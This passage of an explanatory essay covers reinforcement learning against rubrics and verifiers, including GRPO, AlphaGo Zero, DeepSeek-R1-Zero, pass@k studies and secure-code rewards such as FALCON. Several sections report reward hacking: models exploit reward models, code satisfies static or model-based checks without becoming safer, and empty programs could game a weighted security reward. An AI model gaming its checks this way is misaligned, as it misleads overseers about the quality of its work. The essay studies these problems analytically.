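A more accurate grader can't settle a question on which experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict the physicians were explain little of this, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. More detailed cases might therefore help, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

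Some disagreements are about values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 US physicians and 12 models. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options, such as keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or letting them leave. On 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Each model answered every dilemma ten times at temperature 1. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times on 82% of the dilemmas, and it was no less consistent on those that divided the physicians.

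Repeated answers from one model don't reproduce the range of advice a patient might get from different doctors. A single doctor asked ten times would probably be consistent too, though the study asked each physician only once. The models also differed from one another in their priorities about as much as the physicians did. But a model's consistency affects more people, because a single model may advise millions of patients who would otherwise have seen many different doctors.

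The study estimated each respondent's priorities from their choices. Most models fell within the range of the individual physicians, but four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave the patient's autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These percentages are rough. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, only two of the 12 models kept the same full ranking of values, although largely the same models were still furthest from the physicians. The panel was also a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centres.

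Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether rubric training makes models this consistent, but it would push them in that direction. Suppose physicians split 60 to 40 on a dilemma, and the rubric gives the whole reward to the majority's choice, however close the vote was. A model that initially chose each option half the time would choose the majority's option 98% of the time after training at β = 0.25.

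### Whose standard

Whether a rubric improves on typical practice depends on who writes it. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes a global network of physicians who review OpenAI's model outputs, identify failures and develop evaluation criteria. In much of the published training research, however, another language model writes the rubric from a reference answer. If that answer recommends the antibiotic, the rubric will probably award points for it.

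Rubrics could also draw on published clinical guidelines. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a suggestion by Mutisya and colleagues that relying on expert opinion instead of version-controlled guidelines may increase disagreement. A guideline has named authors and a date, so people can check its evidence and update the rubric when the guideline changes. Guidelines suit the antibiotic question, where doctors' habits differ from the evidence. They help less with the psychiatric patient, because doctors can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much weight the patient's wishes deserve.

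For such cases, a rubric would have to reward an answer for asking about the patient's own priorities and letting them change the advice. Rewarding it for presenting both sides instead of choosing one would not be enough, because the models in Chandak and colleagues' study already did much of this. On average, their explanations mentioned 86% of the relevant values, counting both options equally, but the models still made nearly the same recommendation every time.

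## Training against automatic checks

A rubric still needs a grader to judge each answer, but for some tasks a program can check whether an answer is right. It can compare the solution to a contest problem with the answer key, run code on test inputs, or score a finished board game by the rules. Researchers call this kind of program a verifier. A verifier doesn't compare outputs with demonstrations, so it can accept an answer that no demonstrator would have given and reject the most common one.

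In the database example, the verifier might attempt an SQL injection and check whether it works. Joined strings fail this test however many programmers use them. (Someone has to think of writing the test, and ordinary tests often leave security out.)

### Two ways to train

The simpler way is expert iteration, also known as rejection fine-tuning:

1. The model writes several outputs for each task.
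2. The verifier checks them, and the developer discards the ones that fail.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the ones that pass.
4. The improved model writes new outputs, and the cycle repeats.

Training against automatic checks is also filtering, but the model supplies the examples and the filter is much more accurate. A perfect verifier keeps every correct output and no wrong ones, so the ratio a/b is infinite. If 30% of the model's queries are safe, the verifier keeps only those, and an ideal imitator of them never writes an unsafe query. The same holds at 1%, as long as the model writes enough queries to include some safe ones.

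The other way is to use the verifier's results as rewards in reinforcement learning. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G outputs.
2. The verifier gives each output a reward r, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
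4. An update makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely.

The third step is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 outputs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing output gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one output passes, its advantage is 3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a success is reinforced more strongly when it is rare.

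An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves computation by using the group's average reward instead. It also limits how much a single update can change an output's probability, and it usually penalises moving away from a reference model, as training on comparisons does.

Expert iteration learns only from outputs that pass, and it copies them whole. If a solution contains a faulty step but still reaches the right answer, the model learns the faulty step too. GRPO can partly correct for this because it also uses the failures. Suppose n of the G outputs pass, and a certain step appears in k₊ of the passing outputs and k₋ of the failing ones. Adding up the advantages of all the outputs that contain the step gives a total proportional to

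$$\frac{k_+}{n} - \frac{k_-}{G-n}$$

GRPO tends to discourage any step that is more common in failing outputs than in passing ones. If a faulty step appears in one of 4 passing outputs and 6 of 12 failing ones, its rate is 25% among the passes and 50% among the failures, so training makes it less likely. Expert iteration would instead train the model on the 4 passing outputs, including the one that contains the faulty step.

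Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found this difference in an experiment where they could check every step. They trained a small model to reduce strings of letters to a single letter by applying rewriting rules. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Expert iteration improved faster at first, but it levelled off and GRPO overtook it. Most of the shortcuts that expert iteration produced broke the rules, while GRPO increasingly used valid ones.

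### The exploration limit

Both methods need the model to succeed at least occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 1.6% in 16 attempts and 6% in 64. It takes about 700 attempts to reach a 50% chance and about 3,000 to reach 95%.

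When every attempt fails, expert iteration has nothing to train on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO has the same problem. All the rewards are zero, so their mean and every advantage are zero, and the reward doesn't change the model. (In practice, developers add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Questions that the model always gets right contribute nothing either. Training therefore depends on questions of medium difficulty, and the hardest ones, from which the model has most to learn, often have no effect.

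The limit is less strict over a whole training set. With 1,000 questions at p = 0.001, one round of 64 attempts per question should produce a success on about 62 of them. If the questions are similar, learning from those 62 may raise the model's chances on the rest. But if p is one in a million, a round would probably produce no successes.

Unlike a filter on human data, a verifier can reward something that no person has done, but the model has to produce it first. This is easy for a practice that 30% of programmers follow, such as writing safe queries. A model that writes them at the same rate would produce at least one in sixteen attempts 99.7% of the time.

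### Learning Go without human games

Go is the clearest case of an automatic check taking a program beyond human practice. The rules determine who has won, so a program can play against itself and learn from the results. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and used no human games.

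AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a board position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program searches ahead, using the network to explore 1,600 lines of play. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would choose. After each game, training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to train on. This is a version of expert iteration in which the better examples come from looking ahead. DeepMind (2017) describes the gain from each round as small, but the gains add up.

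For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted the human's move 60.4% of the time, a record, and remained better at this than the self-play network. But the self-play program was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Each network did better at the goal it was trained for, whether matching human moves or winning games.

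After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100 games to 0. This better-known result is harder to interpret because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, which alone was worth roughly 1,200 rating points. The human-trained network of the same design is the fairer comparison. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human data and had some hand-designed features.

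AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, then began choosing some previously unknown variations over them. It learned from the results of its own games that these variations were better, a source of information that the chess models trained only on human games did not have.

Go also avoids most of the exploration limit. Even when two players move at random, one of them wins, so the first games contain successes. As the program improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the games competitive, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem is fixed. AlphaGo Zero could also look ahead reliably because it could compute exactly how each move would change the board. Such reliable lookahead is seldom possible when writing a proof or a large program.

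### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known language model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They applied GRPO to a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without supervised fine-tuning first, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

The questions came from mathematics, coding and logic. The model earned a reward for correct answers, which a program checked by comparing final answers with the correct ones or running code against test cases. It also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but nothing for individual reasoning steps. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 outputs per question, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million outputs.

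On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% before training to 77.9% after it, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several of its answers. Both later scores are well above the average human contestant's. The comparison is useful because it measures the same model before and after training, though the scores are unremarkable for a model in 2026. During training, the model's answers also grew much longer, and it more often checked its work and tried other approaches, although none of the rewards required this.

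The gains were mostly on the kinds of task the verifier could check. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general-purpose answers. DeepSeek-R1, a later model also trained with supervised fine-tuning and reward models, scored 87.6% on that test. On AIME it scored 79.8%, only slightly more than R1-Zero.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs. They had no reliable verifier for general tasks such as writing, so they used a reward model for those, but only in the last 400 steps of R1's final training stage, to limit overoptimisation.

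The answer keys were also a source of human knowledge. People didn't have to show R1-Zero how to solve each problem, but someone had to have found the answer. If a key was wrong, training would reward the wrong answer. Go doesn't have this weakness, because its rules determine the winner.

### Finding solutions or repeating them more often

A base model that scores 15.6% already solves some problems. Training might teach it new ways to solve the others, or it might only make it use its best existing methods more reliably. Researchers have argued about which of these happens since 2025, mostly using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes.

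Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after verifier-based training on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the starting models caught up and then solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts per problem. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

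The average formula shows how this can happen. If the model solves problem i with probability p_i, and there are N problems, then

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a base model can overtake its trained version when both get more attempts: training pushes some problems towards certain success and others towards failure. Suppose a test has two problems, which the base model solves 30% and 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 16% to 45%. With seven attempts, the base model is slightly ahead. With 256, it almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only the first.

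Yue and colleagues also checked that the base models weren't just guessing. They read a base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25, at least one solution had correct reasoning. The trained model's solutions also had a fairly high probability under the base model, which suggests the base model could have written them.

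Fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts, presumably because those solutions contained methods that the base model lacked. Yue and colleagues conclude that verifier-based training, as practised at the time, stays within the limits of the base model.

Even if they are right, such training can still take a model beyond typical practice. A model that writes the safe query 30% of the time only needs to write it more often, and imitation training doesn't reward doing so. The dispute matters for solutions that the base model would almost never produce.

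### What repeated attempts can and can't show

If a model never solves a problem in k attempts, its chance of success may still be above zero. By the usual rule of thumb, the chance is probably below 3/k, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.3% for 1,024. An ability that seems new after training might therefore have been present before at a very low rate. But a model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts has the ability only in a weak sense, since someone relying on a single answer would almost never get a correct one.

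Lucky guesses also count as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. This is why Yue and colleagues read the reasoning. They found the same pattern in code, which is a better test because a random program almost never passes a full set of unit tests.

Pass@k also depends on the temperature, the prompt and the maximum answer length. Raising the trained models' temperature to restore some of their variety narrowed the gap but did not close it. A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A developer with a verifier could run a base model 256 times and keep whatever passes, but a user who wants a single answer to a question with no verifier needs a high pass@1.

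Pass@k can show whether training changed which problems a model can solve within a given number of attempts, but not whether the model learned a new method. To determine that, researchers need to examine the solutions or control what the model knew before training.

### Evidence since the original dispute

*ProRL* (2025) was an early reply to Yue and colleagues. As Abdulsalam and colleagues summarise it, *ProRL* argues that training for much longer can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling. The gains were reportedly largest where the starting model was weak.

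Several studies have since looked for a mechanism. Wang and colleagues suggest that a new ability can emerge when a model gets better at the individual steps. If a problem needs five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will solve the problem about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it will solve the problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The model could then go from usually failing even with 128 attempts to usually succeeding within eight, without learning any new kind of step.

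One experiment used GRPO to train models on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, one of them based on a Rubik's Cube, and then tested the models on problems with two to five operations. Their performance correlated with the product of their success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, since the training rewarded only the average.

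The multiplication assumes that the steps succeed independently and that the model can combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared models trained on separate skills with models trained on tasks that combine them, and concluded that training on the skills separately isn't enough for a model to learn to combine them.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) varied which skills a model had before reinforcement learning and whether it could already combine them. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Each problem needed two to four operations, and GRPO rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

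| Training before GRPO | pass@1 before and after | pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The model in the first row performed each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so it never received a reward. A hundred examples were enough for it to produce some correct answers that GRPO could reinforce. GRPO then also made the model solve many more problems within 64 attempts, a larger gain than Yue and colleagues' account would predict.

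A Gemma model in the same experiment shows that a score of zero can be misleading. It too had learned only the separate operations, and it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. After GRPO, it solved 47.6% of them with a single attempt. The likely explanation, which Qu found in the training logs, is that the model could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems some of the time before GRPO.

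The rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues gives more direct evidence that models can learn new methods. They made the harder problems too long to solve by ordinary steps within the model's output limit. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts and none of the hardest 32. Afterward, it could solve some of the hardest problems in 16 attempts because it had learned to merge several steps into one, although its original training had included no merged steps.

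The same effect appeared in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels, with 16 attempts per problem. Before GRPO, it rarely solved any of these problems in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one kind of shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases.

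The output limit makes this result less impressive. With a higher limit, the starting model could perhaps have solved many of the problems the slow way, so GRPO may have taught it a shorter method without extending what it could work out in principle. When the earlier training seldom showed simplifying steps one after another, the model never reliably learned to merge them.

Results on more realistic tasks are mixed. Cai and colleagues tested five models of seven or eight billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary verifier-based training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' results. They then ran three rounds in which they fine-tuned each model on a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then trained it with GRPO. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points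 over the base models. The teacher supplied correct solutions that the models couldn't find themselves, so the gain doesn't come from the verifier alone.

*AuXSpec* (2026) is a stronger counterexample. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. Given 256 attempts at each of about 300 problems, the model solved 85.7% before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. It solved 33 problems only after the training and one only before. The gap shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might have caught up further with more attempts. But with 256 attempts, it still solved fewer problems than the trained model did with eight.

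The model's starting point seems to explain much of the disagreement, as Qu argues. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model partway through pretraining and found gains at both one and 32 attempts. Models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterward. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) found no improvement on a combined task where the base model scored zero.

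*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found both outcomes in one model, which learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. Reinforcement learning raised its pass rate from almost zero to between 60% and 70% on tasks that combined familiar features in new ways, such as a rotating box that also moves. Its pass rate stayed near zero on qualitatively different kinds of motion. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, concludes that reinforcement learning mostly selects and refines patterns from pretraining.

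Verifier-based training can build reliable new combinations of skills a model already has, so the strong claim that it can't add any ability looks wrong. But many ordinary training runs mainly make existing solutions more frequent. No experiment here shows a model learning a method whose component skills it lacked, and the exploration limit is a good reason to think that would be difficult.

### New results in mathematics

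Unsolved problems have no answer key, but a proof checker can still verify an answer. In Lean, the most widely used checker for this purpose, the author writes a proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, whether or not anyone expected the theorem to be true. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

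This independence mattered for matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Decades of human work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Shpilka (2026) wrote up the result for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^(9/4) is a billion, but these figures leave out constant factors that may be too large for the method to be practical.

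On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so no method can achieve a lower one (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the Lean version of the proof and ran it through two separate checking programs, which both accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). A model trained to match researchers' expectations would probably have favoured an exponent of 2.

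In the same year, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Erdos90*, by plby, contains a Lean proof of the counterexample. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's announcement of new results on ten problems, including sphere packing in high dimensions. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens at an existing model's prices.

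These systems have clearly gone beyond established human results, but how much of that comes from training against verifiers is hard to tell. They also learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics in pretraining, and they may have tried many approaches to each problem before finding one that worked. For the ten problems, the model found the arguments first and wrote the Lean proofs afterwards, so Lean confirmed the results but may have played no part in training. Measuring the effect of training against verifiers would require giving the same problems to two copies of a model, only one of them trained that way, and OpenAI's results don't include that comparison.

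## When tests miss what matters: secure and maintainable code

A proof checker tests everything that makes a proof valid, but the tests for a program usually cover only part of what makes it good. Most are functional tests, which check that the program gives the right outputs for a set of inputs. A program can pass them all and still be open to attack or hard to change.

In the database example, both kinds of query find the right customer, so both pass. If a model writes 16 programs for a task and all of them pass, GRPO gives every one an advantage of zero, however many are open to SQL injection. When some fail, training favours the ones that work, which changes the safe share only if safe and unsafe programs pass at different rates. If they pass equally often, the share stays at 30%. It could also fall. Suppose that parameters are slightly harder to get right, so that 60% of the safe programs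 pass and 90% of the unsafe ones do. By the formula for filters, the safe share of the passing programs is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.7} \approx 0.22$$

A model trained on these tests could become a much more reliable programmer and a slightly less safe one.

### Code that works but can be attacked

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) measured how often working programs are insecure. They gave models 392 tasks that involved writing a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. They tested whether each program worked, then tried real exploits on it. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs 62% of the time. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. Models did worse in less popular frameworks, where they presumably had fewer examples to learn from.

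Agents now produce working code far more often, but much of it is still insecure. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks in which an agent edits an existing Python project. Each task has separate functional and security tests. GPT-5.4, running in the coding tool OpenCode, met the functional standard on 93.0% of tasks and the security standard on 28.5%.

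Improving functionality brought only limited progress on security. In another tool, SWE-agent, the same model scored 54.3% on functionality and 17.7% on security, so switching to OpenCode raised the scores by 39 and 11 points. Averaged over three tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored well above GPT-5.4 on functionality (81.9% against 68.8%), but both met the security standard on only about a fifth of tasks. The security scores look especially low because a change must pass all of a task's security tests to meet the standard. GPT-5.4's changes passed 78% of the individual tests on average, but a single remaining vulnerability may be enough for an attacker.

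Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, has tested more than 150 models on shorter pieces of code. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covers 80 tasks in four languages. Each task calls for a function that could be written securely or insecurely, but the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the result. The code was secure 55% of the time. Since 2023, the share of code with valid syntax has risen from about 50% to 95%, while the secure share has stayed between 45% and 55%. The best results, 70% to 72%, came from GPT-5 models with extended reasoning, which suggests that models can write secure code more often than they do by default.

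Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, based on summer data, put the average at 56% and GPT-5.5, the best of 11 new models, at 68%. Models built for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. We would expect this if the extra coding training mostly rewarded code that works.

The spring results varied widely by type of flaw. Models avoided weak encryption 86% of the time and SQL injection 82% of the time, so the mistake in the database example is now among those they handle best. They avoided cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code ends up in a page that other people view, only 15% of the time. They avoided log injection, where a user can enter text that adds fake entries to a program's records, only 13% of the time.

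Java scored by far the lowest, at 29%, while the other three languages scored between 57% and 62%. Veracode hypothesizes that models have learned from millions of lines of old Java code written before modern security frameworks existed. This is plausible and matches what happens with outdated library calls, but the company reports no test of it. Its scanner may also be stricter on Java.

Veracode has a commercial interest in these findings, and only its own scanner checked the code for flaws. Each type of flaw has the same number of tasks, so the four rates should average 55%, but they average 49%, probably because the figures cover different sets of models. The broad pattern still agrees with the two benchmarks Veracode had no part in.

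### Adding security to the reward

The obvious remedy is to reward security too. Le and colleagues use a simple weighted sum:

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{func}} + \lambda\,r_{\text{sec}}$$

Here r_func is the share of functional tests the program passes, and r_sec is the score from a security check, 1 if the code looks secure and 0 if it doesn't. With λ at 0.5, a working safe query earns 1 and a working unsafe one earns 0.5. By the formula for training on comparisons, this difference would raise the share of safe queries from 30% to 76% at β = 0.25.

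But an empty program also scores 0.5 under this sum, because it contains nothing to attack. A model that is struggling with a task can therefore score as high by writing nothing as by writing code that works but is unsafe.

A security check also needs tasks on which programs can fail it. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a small model with a similar reward, using the scanner Bandit to check its code for risky patterns. They tested each version of the model on 20 contest-style problems. Bandit flagged none of the programs, so every version got a perfect security score. Such problems mostly involve reading input and printing an answer, which leaves few chances to write a vulnerability. If Bandit also flagged nothing during training, the model learned nothing from the security score.

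Bandit is a static analyser, meaning it looks for known patterns in code without running it. SafeCoder relied on another static analyser, CodeQL. A developer can instead train a model to score code for security, but that model doesn't run the code either.

### Judging what a program does

Le and colleagues' method, FALCON, attacks the program and examines what happens. It has four steps:

1. A language model, the attacker, writes several short scripts called probes for each function that the new code changes. Each probe calls the function with a hostile input, such as a customer name that contains a database command. The attacker is not allowed to state what the result should be.
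2. FALCON discards probes that would produce false evidence. One might replace the function it is meant to test, for example, or read a secret file itself and then report a leak.
3. It runs the remaining probes in an isolated environment and records outputs, errors and side effects.
4. A verifier judges the record. It looks for crashes, then applies 21 fixed rules, each describing what a particular kind of successful attack looks like. When FALCON is used to repair code, a language model decides any cases that the rules leave open.

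The rule for SQL injection checks the query that reached the database software. If the hostile text is part of the command instead of a separate parameter, the program fails the check. The result depends on what the program did with the input, so rewriting the code to look safer doesn't help.

Judging a record of a program running is much easier than judging its source code. On test cases with known answers, GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time when it read the record and 61% when it read the code. The crash check and the fixed rules, which use no language model, were right 97.5% of the time, and CodeQL was right 57%.

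Those test cases already included the hostile inputs, so the figures don't measure how well FALCON finds flaws, which seems to be the weaker part. GPT-5.4 exposed a flaw in 20% of the programs it attacked with one probe per task and in 40% with 10 to 20 probes, and the rate was still rising.

Before using FALCON for training, Le and colleagues tested it as a guide for repairs. GPT-5.4-mini revised its programs over five rounds, using feedback from one of four checks. Hidden tests measured how many programs both worked and were secure.

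| Source of feedback | Rise in programs the check judged secure | Rise on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | 16.0 points | None |
| Language model writing tests with expected results | 11.8 points | Fell by 1.7 points |

The model got better at satisfying each of the last two checks, but its programs didn't improve. This overoptimisation appeared after only five rounds of revision, without any training.

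### Six security rewards compared

A check needs to be far more robust in reinforcement learning, because the model makes many thousands of attempts. Le and colleagues used GRPO to train the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. They kept the functional half of the reward the same and tried six versions of the security half. One used REAL, which relies on a static analyser. Another used SecCodePRM, a model trained to score code for security, and a third used FALCON. The other three each averaged the scores from two of these.

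Training used 655 tasks, with three runs for each setting. A small model wrote all of FALCON's probes in advance to save computation. Training did not use the language-model judge, so the security score fell to zero only when a program crashed or broke one of the fixed rules. Le and colleagues chose this cautious version because false alarms would teach the model to write overdefensive code that doesn't work.

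The table gives the share of programs that were both working and secure on 164 tasks held out of training, as measured by the benchmark's own tests.

| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser (REAL) | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned scorer (SecCodePRM) | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyser and learned scorer | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
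| FALCON and static analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and learned scorer | 52.0% | 77.3% |

The training reward kept rising for all six models, so a developer watching only that number would have thought every run was going well. But the smaller model's held-out score eventually fell with both the static analyser and the learned scorer, which looks like overoptimisation again.

Averaging the static analyser with the learned scorer did not help. Both judge code without running it, so they may well miss the same flaws. Adding either one to FALCON helped. Le and colleagues suggest that evidence from running the code constrains the other score while the model still benefits from that score's guidance.

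Some of the differences are too small to rely on. With 164 tasks, the two-point gap between FALCON alone and FALCON with the static analyser at seven billion parameters amounts to three or four programs. Oddly, the learned scorer, the worst reward by itself, was also part of the best combination at one size but not the other. FALCON's lead over the two rivals is more convincing because it is at least ten points at both sizes.

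The held-out tests may favour FALCON somewhat, because they run the programs, as it does. That doesn't seem a serious objection, since how a program behaves when attacked is what matters to its users. A bigger concern is that the probes never changed, so in a longer run a model might learn to survive only those attacks.

FALCON's benefits were also much smaller on larger programs. When it checked agents' work on SusVibes and sent flawed code back for repair, the share of tasks that met the security standard rose by three to five percentage points on average, for example from 28.5% to 32.8% for GPT-5.4 in OpenCode. Part of the reason may be that each agent's own model also served as the attacker. A model that can't recognize a weakness won't avoid it when writing code or test for it when attacking.

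### Keeping secure code useful

SecCoderX, a method from February 2026, deals directly with the problem of the empty program. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect vulnerabilities and used its verdicts as a reward. They had 24,000 coding tasks and considered functional tests for all of them too expensive. As a substitute, they compared each program with the one the same model had written before training. The reward is

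$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

Correct formatting earns an r_fmt of 1. Code that the detector considers secure earns an r_vul of 2, and other code earns 0. The length score, r_len, is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, and it drops as low as −2 outside that range. The last score, r_ast, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the code's structure matches the original's.

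A secure program of normal length with a structural similarity of 0.9 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.8, or 7.8. An insecure program of normal length scores 2. An empty program counts as secure, but the length penalty lowers its score to 1 + 2 − 2 − 4, or −3. So writing nothing scores worse than writing unsafe code, whereas the two score the same under the weighted sum.

The gains were modest. Across two security benchmarks, the share of secure code from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while its functionality score fell from 57.3 to 56.3. A combined score, which counts a secure program only to the extent that it works, rose from 32.5 to 35.8. Fine-tuning the same model on security repairs with SafeCoder lowered the combined score to 20.2, mainly because the functionality score fell to 40.4. The SafeCoder paper had reported much better results for other models.

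It isn't clear that the structure score was worth including. Without it, functionality was 5.6 points lower, but security was 2.0 points higher and the combined score was slightly higher. Comparing new code with old also encourages the model to keep its earlier habits. If the original program was wrong, or the secure version needs a different structure, the reward discourages the better program.

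The detector is another weak point because, in tests, only 59% of the code it flagged was vulnerable on average. Le and colleagues' results with a different learned scorer are a reason to worry about longer training, but nobody has compared SecCoderX with FALCON on the same tasks.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

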